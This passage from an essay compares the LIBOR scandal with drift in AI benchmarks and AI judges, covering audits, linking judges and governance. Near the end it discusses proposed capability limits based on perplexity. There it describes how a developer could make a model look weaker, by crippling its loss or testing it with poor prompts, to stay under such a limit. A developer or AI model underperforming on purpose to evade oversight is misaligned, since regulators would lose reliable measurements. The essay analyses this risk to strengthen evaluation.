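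Nearly identical quotes were a warning sign in LIBOR's panel, but close agreement among AI judges is harder to interpret because they should agree on easy items. Evaluators have had more success with screens for other odd patterns, such as Zhang and Yang's check for a judge that gives most answers the same score. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) applied another screen to nine benchmarks. The screen works out what pattern of passes and failures a sound question should produce across many models, then flags questions that fall outside the expected range. For example, a question that weak models pass and strong models fail would be suspicious. Experts who reviewed the flagged questions found problems in up to 84% of them.

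Snider and Youle's test, which looks for quotes that stop at the most profitable place, might work on AI developers. It has no obvious use on an AI judge, because the judge gains nothing from any particular score. If a company releases a system only when it scores 80 or more, and its staff keep adjusting the system or the judge until it does, scores of 80 and 81 will be suspiciously common and scores of 78 and 79 rare. This is only a proposal, and it would need the results of many releases, including unpublished ones.

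LIBOR also jumped when newspapers questioned it. Press coverage doesn't affect an AI judge, and if its scores move when the prompt says an expert will check its work, that shows only that it is sensitive to wording. Confronting a judge with evidence is more useful. *Unanimously Wrong* searched for documents that contradicted each unanimous medical answer, then asked the question again with those documents. Between 14% and 27% of the wrong answers changed, compared with 3% to 6% of the right ones. An instruction to play devil's advocate, with no documents, changed none of 746 answers. A changed answer is therefore some evidence that the original was wrong, but most of the wrong answers didn't change.

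The original signal should work better with human graders, because they know when someone is watching. An evaluator could tell a random half of the panel that experts will recheck their work. If that half grades differently, the rest may have been rushing or using a chatbot. Evaluators could try this on any paid panel, though it too is a proposal rather than an established method.

Reports from people close to the work have already proved useful in AI. Physicists noticed that AI models were more helpful in their research than the models' test scores suggested, much as the funding desks had noticed that banks were paying more than they quoted. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Sous (2026) followed this up by having physics faculty and graduate researchers review six benchmarks. They audited answers that had been marked wrong and traced most of them to faults in the questions,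 answer keys or grading. After corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, and from 61.0% to 87.2% on CMT-Benchmark, a set of problems in condensed-matter theory. The reviewers also dropped some questions they couldn't repair, so the scores before and after don't cover quite the same test.

An evaluator can ask graders, preferably anonymously, about things that a table of scores leaves out, such as which criteria they find impossible to apply and where they guess. Asking an AI judge is less informative, because its explanation is more output from the same model and may not describe how the model reached the verdict. Omni-Judge, for example, accepted a correct answer but gave wrong reasons.

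The biggest difference from LIBOR is motive. The banks' errors had a predictable direction because somebody gained from them. Most AI drift benefits nobody, so the errors can go either way, and a test that looks for somebody's advantage won't find them. But nobody is hiding the drift, and an evaluator who has kept the judge's files can rerun the judge on last year's answers. Regulators couldn't do the same with LIBOR, because Barclays couldn't go back and borrow in the market of September 2007.

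Some people gain from an AI score, including developers who choose their own judge, companies that enter several variants on Arena, and graders whose pay depends on speed. These cases are closely comparable to LIBOR. The traders' messages were the strongest evidence against Barclays, and the equivalent here is a log of every change to the judge, its prompt or the answer key, showing who asked for the change and how it affected their own results.

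## Correcting, replacing or retiring a failed reference

When an alarm sounds, the evaluator should stop using the score for decisions but keep grading and saving outputs, which will help show what went wrong. The evaluator should also mark the score as suspended on any dashboard that still shows it. If a release decision can't wait, the evaluator can use recent audit labels instead of the reference. In the earlier audit example, 400 labels without the judge gave a margin of error of 4.3 points, which is small enough to detect a collapse in quality but not a small decline.

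The remedy depends on the cause, so the evaluator then has to use the anchors, fresh audits and relabelling to find out what caused the drift. If a provider has updated the judge, the evaluator may be able to return to a dated version. That won't help if the systems being judged have outgrown the judge, because the dated version is the one that failed. If facts have changed, most of the answer key is still sound and only the expired entries need new answers.

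### How far back the error reaches

Drift nearly always starts before the alarm. The usual CUSUM estimate of when drift started is just after *S* was last at zero. In the earlier example, that was the second week, and the alarm sounded in the fourth. The estimate is rough, because a small fall in agreement can go unnoticed for months. Until there is better evidence, it is safer to distrust every score since the last clean audit.

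Saved outputs let auditors work out more precisely when the judge went wrong. Suppose an audit found the judge sound last December and another finds it badly off this December. Auditors can regrade a sample from June, then one from March or September depending on the result, and at most four samples will identify the month. This works only if the change was sudden; if it was gradual, they have to estimate how far off the judge was at several dates.

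How to correct an error in an answer key depends on when the entry became wrong. An entry that was wrong from the start affects every score the benchmark has produced, but if the entry was right until the fact changed, marks given before the change can stand.

### Choosing a remedy

Correction suits an answer key whose wrong entries people can identify, or a judge whose error is moderate and regularly measured on current outputs. A judge that no longer tells good answers from bad needs replacing. When Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, no adjustment to the scores could have shown which of those proposals were better.

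Retirement makes sense when a test no longer separates the systems people care about and repairing it would take more work than the result justifies. MMLU has fallen out of use this way, though nobody formally retired it. The newsletter Understanding AI traces its scores from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025, and notes that AI companies have since stopped reporting them, presumably because they had stopped improving. It puts the highest honest score at about 93% because some questions are faulty, though that ceiling is approximate, since a model can still match the answer key on some of those questions. When a test is abandoned without notice, its old scores keep circulating without a warning. A dated notice could give the reason for retirement and state which past comparisons still hold.

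Whichever remedy evaluators choose, they should restate past results. They should show the old and new scores side by side, each labelled with the version of the reference that produced it, as Epoch AI does for the two versions of FrontierMath. If nobody saved a system's outputs, its old score should keep the old version's label and stay out of new comparisons.

### Linking an old judge to a new one

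Linking means scoring the same outputs with both the old and new references so that results from before and after the change can be compared. For example, two judges might grade the same 400 saved outputs.

| | New judge passes | New judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge passes | 248 | 40 | 288 |
| Old judge fails | 16 | 96 | 112 |
| Total | 264 | 136 | 400 |

The old judge passes 72% and the new one 66%, so the shift is −6 points. The variance formula from the audit applies here too, with the two kinds of disagreement (10% and 4%) in place of the judge's two kinds of error:

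standard error = √[ (0.10 + 0.04 − 0.06²) / 400 ] = 0.018,

which gives a margin of about 3.6 points. If each judge had graded a different 400 outputs, the margin would have been 6.4 points, because luck in the choice of outputs would have added to the difference.

With this link, a system that scored 65% under the old judge last year would score about 59% on the new scale. That assumes the new judge is stricter by the same amount on every system, which is reasonable if the judges differ only in that the new one has a higher standard for, say, citing sources, and all the systems cite about equally well.

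A link makes two sets of scores comparable but doesn't show that either is right, so the new judge still needs its own audit. The overlap also has to happen before the provider retires the old model, because after that the team can't run it on new outputs and has only the verdicts it saved.

### When a constant shift misleads

Suppose the old judge, like Omni-Judge, rejects correct answers that look unfamiliar. It rejects 2% of correct answers to easy questions and 20% of correct answers to hard ones, and never accepts a wrong answer. The new judge makes no mistakes. Half of the questions are easy and half are hard.

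| | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| Right on easy questions | 80% | 96% |
| Right on hard questions | 20% | 80% |
| Score from the new judge | 50.0% | 88.0% |
| Score from the old judge | 47.2% | 79.0% |
| Shift | +2.8 | +9.0 |

An evaluator who measured the shift on the older system and applied it to the newer one would report 81.8% instead of 88%. Using separate shifts for easy and hard questions wouldn't fix this. On hard questions, the shift is 4 points for the older system and 16 for the newer one, because the newer system has four times as many right answers for the old judge to reject.

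A constant shift also can't correct a comparison between systems. The newer system's real lead is 38 points, but the old judge's scores give a lead of 31.8, and adding the same number to both scores doesn't change that. The ranking stays the same too, so a constant shift doesn't help if the evaluator replaced the judge because a ranking looked wrong.

The Omni-MATH-2 scores confirm this with real judges. Switching from Omni-Judge to GPT-5 mini raised the five models' scores by an average of about 3.5 points. Adding that average to every model's Omni-Judge score would have put Kimi K2 Thinking ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, 90.5% to 86.9%, but GPT-5 mini put Gemini 3 Pro ahead, 89.9% to 86.9%.

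An evaluator can check whether a constant is good enough by measuring the shift separately on a weak, a middling and a strong system. At the disagreement rates in the first example, 400 outputs from each system would give a margin of about 5 points on the difference between two shifts, so the check could easily miss a smaller difference. If the outputs still exist, regrading all of them with the new judge is better because it removes the need to estimate a shift.

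Linking a new benchmark to an old one is harder, because the questions differ too. The usual solution relies on systems that have taken both. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* summarises how one index does this with item response theory, the family of models that exam boards use. In its simplest form,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*C* − *D*)),

where *C* is a system's capability and *D* a benchmark's difficulty. If system A scores 50% on an old test and 12% on a new one, the new test is harder by about 2 units. If system B scores 50% on the new test, it is about 2 units more capable than A and should score about 88% on the old one, even though it never took it. The method needs only some of the results for each model. But if an old test's key is full of errors, the errors affect the link as well, and a single number for capability can't describe a system that is strong in mathematics and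 weak in medicine.

### Replacing LIBOR's quotes with real loans

After the Barclays settlement, the obvious way to fix LIBOR was to base it on the rates of actual loans instead of banks' opinions, but banks made so few of these loans that this was difficult. The British government's Wheatley Review of 2012 recommended keeping the banks' submissions but supporting them with transaction data. It also recommended ending LIBOR in five currencies and at six little-used maturities.

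A transaction-based rate could reduce noise by averaging loans from several days, and Duffie, Skeie and Vickery (2013) measured by how much in *A Sampling-Window Approach to Transactions-Based Libor Fixing*. If loan rates vary independently around the market rate, the noise in their weighted average, relative to a single loan, is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, where each weight is a loan's share of the total value. For loans of $40 million and $60 million, that is √(0.4² + 0.6²), or 0.72. Five equal loans a day would give 0.45, and a ten-day window of 50 such loans would give 0.14. A wider window also makes any single loan less useful to a manipulator.

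A benchmark averaged over several days is slow to reflect changes. If the market rate jumps by 50 basis points today, nine of the days in a ten-day average still predate the jump, so the benchmark rises by only 5 basis points. Averaging ten weeks of audits of an AI judge has the same drawback.

*Reforming LIBOR and Other Financial-Market Benchmarks* (Duffie and Stein, 2014) made the fullest case for basing benchmarks on transactions. Duffie and Stein had both led groups that advised the Financial Stability Board, an international body, on these reforms, so they were partly defending their own recommendations. They argued that a benchmark should be hard to manipulate, with supervision as a second line of defence. They wanted to count banks' borrowing from all large investors, because loans between banks alone were too rare. A pilot covering 40% to 45% of this wider market found 25 to 30 three-month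 transactions on a typical day, worth about $1 billion, but only 3 to 8 on the quietest days.

This made the benchmark more robust but a worse fit, because it mixed different kinds of borrowing. Its robustness was also limited. About $100 trillion of swaps referred to three-month LIBOR, roughly 100,000 times the borrowing on a typical day. That $100 trillion is the total outstanding, but even the swaps traded in a day were about 1,000 times the day's borrowing. A trader with a large enough position could profit by borrowing at a deliberately bad rate to move the average, so using real loans would not remove the motive to cheat.

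Duffie and Stein therefore proposed two benchmarks. An improved LIBOR would serve banks that wanted loan payments to follow their own funding costs. Most swaps would move to a nearly riskless rate based on a much larger market, such as the one for overnight loans secured by US Treasury securities, where lending came to about $590 billion a day.

Traders worried that riskless rates would behave oddly in a crisis, when investors rush into government debt. Duffie and Stein thought this concern was easy to exaggerate, citing a correlation of 0.995 between the three-month Treasury bill rate and another nearly riskless rate. But two interest rates that both follow the central bank over a decade will correlate strongly even if their weekly changes differ, and the correlation between the weekly changes in these two rates was only 0.56. Someone hedging a position for a month would care more about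 the weekly changes. An evaluator can make a similar mistake by measuring how often two judges agree on systems of very different quality, since even poor judges agree that a 2026 model beats one from 2023.

### Why LIBOR outlasted the scandal

Dollar LIBOR continued for 12 years after the Barclays settlement because so many contracts used it. According to Duffie and Stein, it set the rate for 97% of the $3.4 trillion in syndicated loans, which several lenders make together, and for 65% of the $107 trillion in dollar swaps.

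Most swap traders used LIBOR because everyone else did, which made trades quick and cheap. Most didn't particularly want to track banks' credit risk. Suppose a better-fitting benchmark is worth $1 per trade to each trader, but trading in a nearly empty market costs $3. A trader who switches alone loses $2 per trade, even though each would gain $1 if they all switched together. So each trader stays, even if they all agree the benchmark is bad. Duffie and Stein concluded that the authorities might have to coordinate the move.

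Old contracts were another obstacle. Many had a fallback for a day or two without LIBOR, such as using the last published rate, but no sensible provision for its permanent end. Changing the definition of LIBOR itself risked lawsuits from whichever side lost money.

In 2017 a committee convened by the Federal Reserve chose the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), which is based on overnight loans secured by Treasury securities, as its preferred alternative to dollar Libor. In July of that year Andrew Bailey, head of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's successor to the FSA, announced that the FCA would stop persuading or compelling banks to submit Libor quotes after 2021. He noted that the panel banks had made only 15 loans of a suitable size in one currency and maturity in all of 2016.

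On 5 March 2021 the FCA set the dates after which each LIBOR rate would end or no longer represent the market. Under an Act passed that April, the FCA can designate a critical benchmark as unrepresentative, which bars most new use, and order the administrator to calculate it differently. This gave the FCA legal authority to declare a benchmark unfit while it was still being published daily.

### The 26-point link

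Old contracts moved from LIBOR to SOFR through a link with a constant shift. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association, the trade body for derivatives, set the shift at the median difference between the two rates over the five years before the FCA's announcement. For three-month dollar LIBOR this was 0.26161 percentage points, or about 26 basis points, so a loan at LIBOR plus 2% became one at SOFR plus about 2.26%. Each maturity had its own shift, from about 11 basis points for one month to 43 for six months.

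The fixed spread ended arguments about what each contract was worth, and nobody could manipulate it afterwards, but it was right only on average. Three-month LIBOR was below 0.2% on the day of the announcement, so the actual gap between LIBOR and SOFR was under 0.2 percentage points. In a crisis the error could be far larger, because banks' borrowing costs rise while rates on loans backed by government debt may fall. If a bank's funding cost rose to 3 percentage points above SOFR, the fixed spread would leave it about $68,500 short over three months on a $10 million loan.

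Banks stopped submitting dollar quotes after 30 June 2023. For contracts that couldn't switch in time, the FCA required a "synthetic" LIBOR, made from a SOFR-based rate plus the fixed spread, until the end of September 2024. A 2022 US law had also made SOFR the replacement rate in many contracts that had no workable alternative. Duffie and Stein's second benchmark was adopted, but their improved LIBOR for bank loans did not last because too little borrowing remained to support it.

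### Who can declare an AI test unfit

No AI benchmark has an equivalent of the FCA. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and then withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, but other developers could keep advertising their results on both. OpenAI also competes on these tests, and a company that has fallen behind on a benchmark has an obvious motive to call it broken. It therefore matters that OpenAI published its audits, which make its reasons fairly easy to check.

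In July 2013, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together securities regulators, published 19 principles setting out the duties of those who run financial benchmarks. Duffie and Stein cite the principles to support basing benchmarks on transactions, but the principles also cover governance. Several of them transfer easily to AI.

| IOSCO principle for a benchmark's administrator | Equivalent for an AI benchmark |
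|---|---|
| Disclose and manage conflicts of interest | State who paid for the test, who owns it and who can see it |
| Rank data sources, with judgement used openly | Prefer running code or checking proofs to a judge's opinion |
| Publish the method and consult on major changes | Version the key, judge and prompt, and announce changes |
| Plan in writing for the benchmark's possible end | Name a successor and allow time for linking |
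| Keep records for five years and allow audits | Save outputs and verdicts, and let outsiders regrade a sample |

FrontierMath shows why the first row matters. The public learned that OpenAI had funded the benchmark only in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced a striking score on it for o3. In January 2025, Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu acknowledged that Epoch's contract had prevented earlier disclosure, that Epoch should have pushed harder to tell the contributing mathematicians, and that OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was verbal. Epoch now publishes a conflict-of-interest statement describing OpenAI's access.

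That disclosure lets readers discount the scores, but Epoch still depends on a customer whose models it grades. A written ban on training on the test would be better than a verbal one, and a contract guaranteeing the maintainer's right to publish bad results would also help. An outside group could also keep part of the test hidden from the funder.

AI researchers have proposed similar duties. *BetterBench*, a 2024 framework by Reuel and colleagues at Stanford, lists 46 good practices for benchmarks and includes maintenance and retirement in a benchmark's life cycle. The main objection is cost. The second review of SWE-Bench Pro required 1,430 individual reviews, because five engineers examined each of 286 flagged tasks. If each review took an hour at $100 an hour, the total would be $143,000, before any repairs. A university group that built a benchmark for one paper rarely has that much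 money, so imposing strict duties on everyone could leave testing to the companies that can afford it, and those companies are often the ones being tested.

British law reduces this problem by applying its strictest rules only to benchmarks it classes as critical. Rules for AI tests could likewise apply full duties only to those that support safety decisions or legal limits. Having developers pay into a common fund would be less awkward than having one company pay for one test, because no single company could threaten to withdraw the whole budget.

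The other objection is that audits threaten secrecy, because auditors need to see private questions and each additional reader could leak them. Publishing a correction also reveals the question, so the maintainer may have to drop it from future tests. These problems justify restricting who sees the questions, but not skipping audits. A maintainer can show a random sample to a few outsiders under contract, then publish the error rate and the number of corrections without releasing the questions.

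### A yardstick that developers would want to fail

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed tying limits on AI to one family of measurements. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so better models score lower. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one), and its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one eighth would have a perplexity of 8.

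Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. A developer would have to prove its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman didn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

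Perplexity is attractive as a reference because it requires no judge or experts, and it keeps falling after models have reached the top score on an ordinary test. But it covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning afterwards. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that OpenAI's pretraining scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

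Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called loss an excellent research tool but named three drawbacks to using it as a limit, the first being that it misses later training. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used, which compare OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

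| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. The capability scores, which Anthropic calculated, are themselves a reference, but a few faulty benchmarks would not easily explain a 22-point gap between two models with the same loss.

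Kaplan's second objection, as reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), is that a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, and that this would cost almost nothing. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Such a model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to tokens that do occur.

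In a subtler version, the developer of a model with a loss of 2.00 makes it give 1.3% of the correct tokens a hundredth of their proper probability. This raises the loss by 0.013 × log 100, or 0.06, which is 3%. In Faisal's figures, GPT-4.5's loss was about 3% lower than GPT-4o's, so this small handicap could hide an advance of that size. A little further training might undo the handicap. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would catch crude tricks by inspecting the training data and algorithms. They are less sure that anyone could define gaming clearly, since a developer might have honest reasons to change how it splits text into tokens.

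The third drawback is that even honest developers will put more effort into reinforcement learning if a rule limits only pretraining. Kaplan considers reinforcement learning more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds another of Anthropic's concerns, that developers could spend the waiting time finding better training methods and then advance quickly once the limit was relaxed.

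These are strong objections to a limit based on perplexity alone, but Pachocki had proposed "perplexity and other measurements" and had acknowledged the problem of later training. Larsen and colleagues concluded that even an imperfect limit would be worth adopting if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because developers could amend it as problems appeared. Kaplan wants to track capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research, with outside auditors working inside the laboratories. Both companies would be bound by the rule, so neither is a neutral judge of which measure it should use.

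Kaplan's alternatives would create the same incentive, because any limit on capability rewards a low score. People investigate leaderboard scores that seem too high, but a developer trying to stay under a limit would want its model to look weak. It could test the model with poor instructions or too little computing time, and it would have no reason to report a faulty answer key that marked the model's right answers wrong. For example, a rule restricting models that scored above 60% on FrontierMath's main set would have left GPT-5.4 Pro unrestricted until Epoch corrected the test, which raised the model's score from 50% to 82.5%.

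Such a rule should therefore specify a body that can declare the test unfit, a successor test, and a method for converting the threshold, provisions of a kind the old LIBOR contracts lacked. Correcting the FrontierMath answer key raised the scores of models that had not improved, so keeping the threshold at 60% would have immediately made the limit much stricter.
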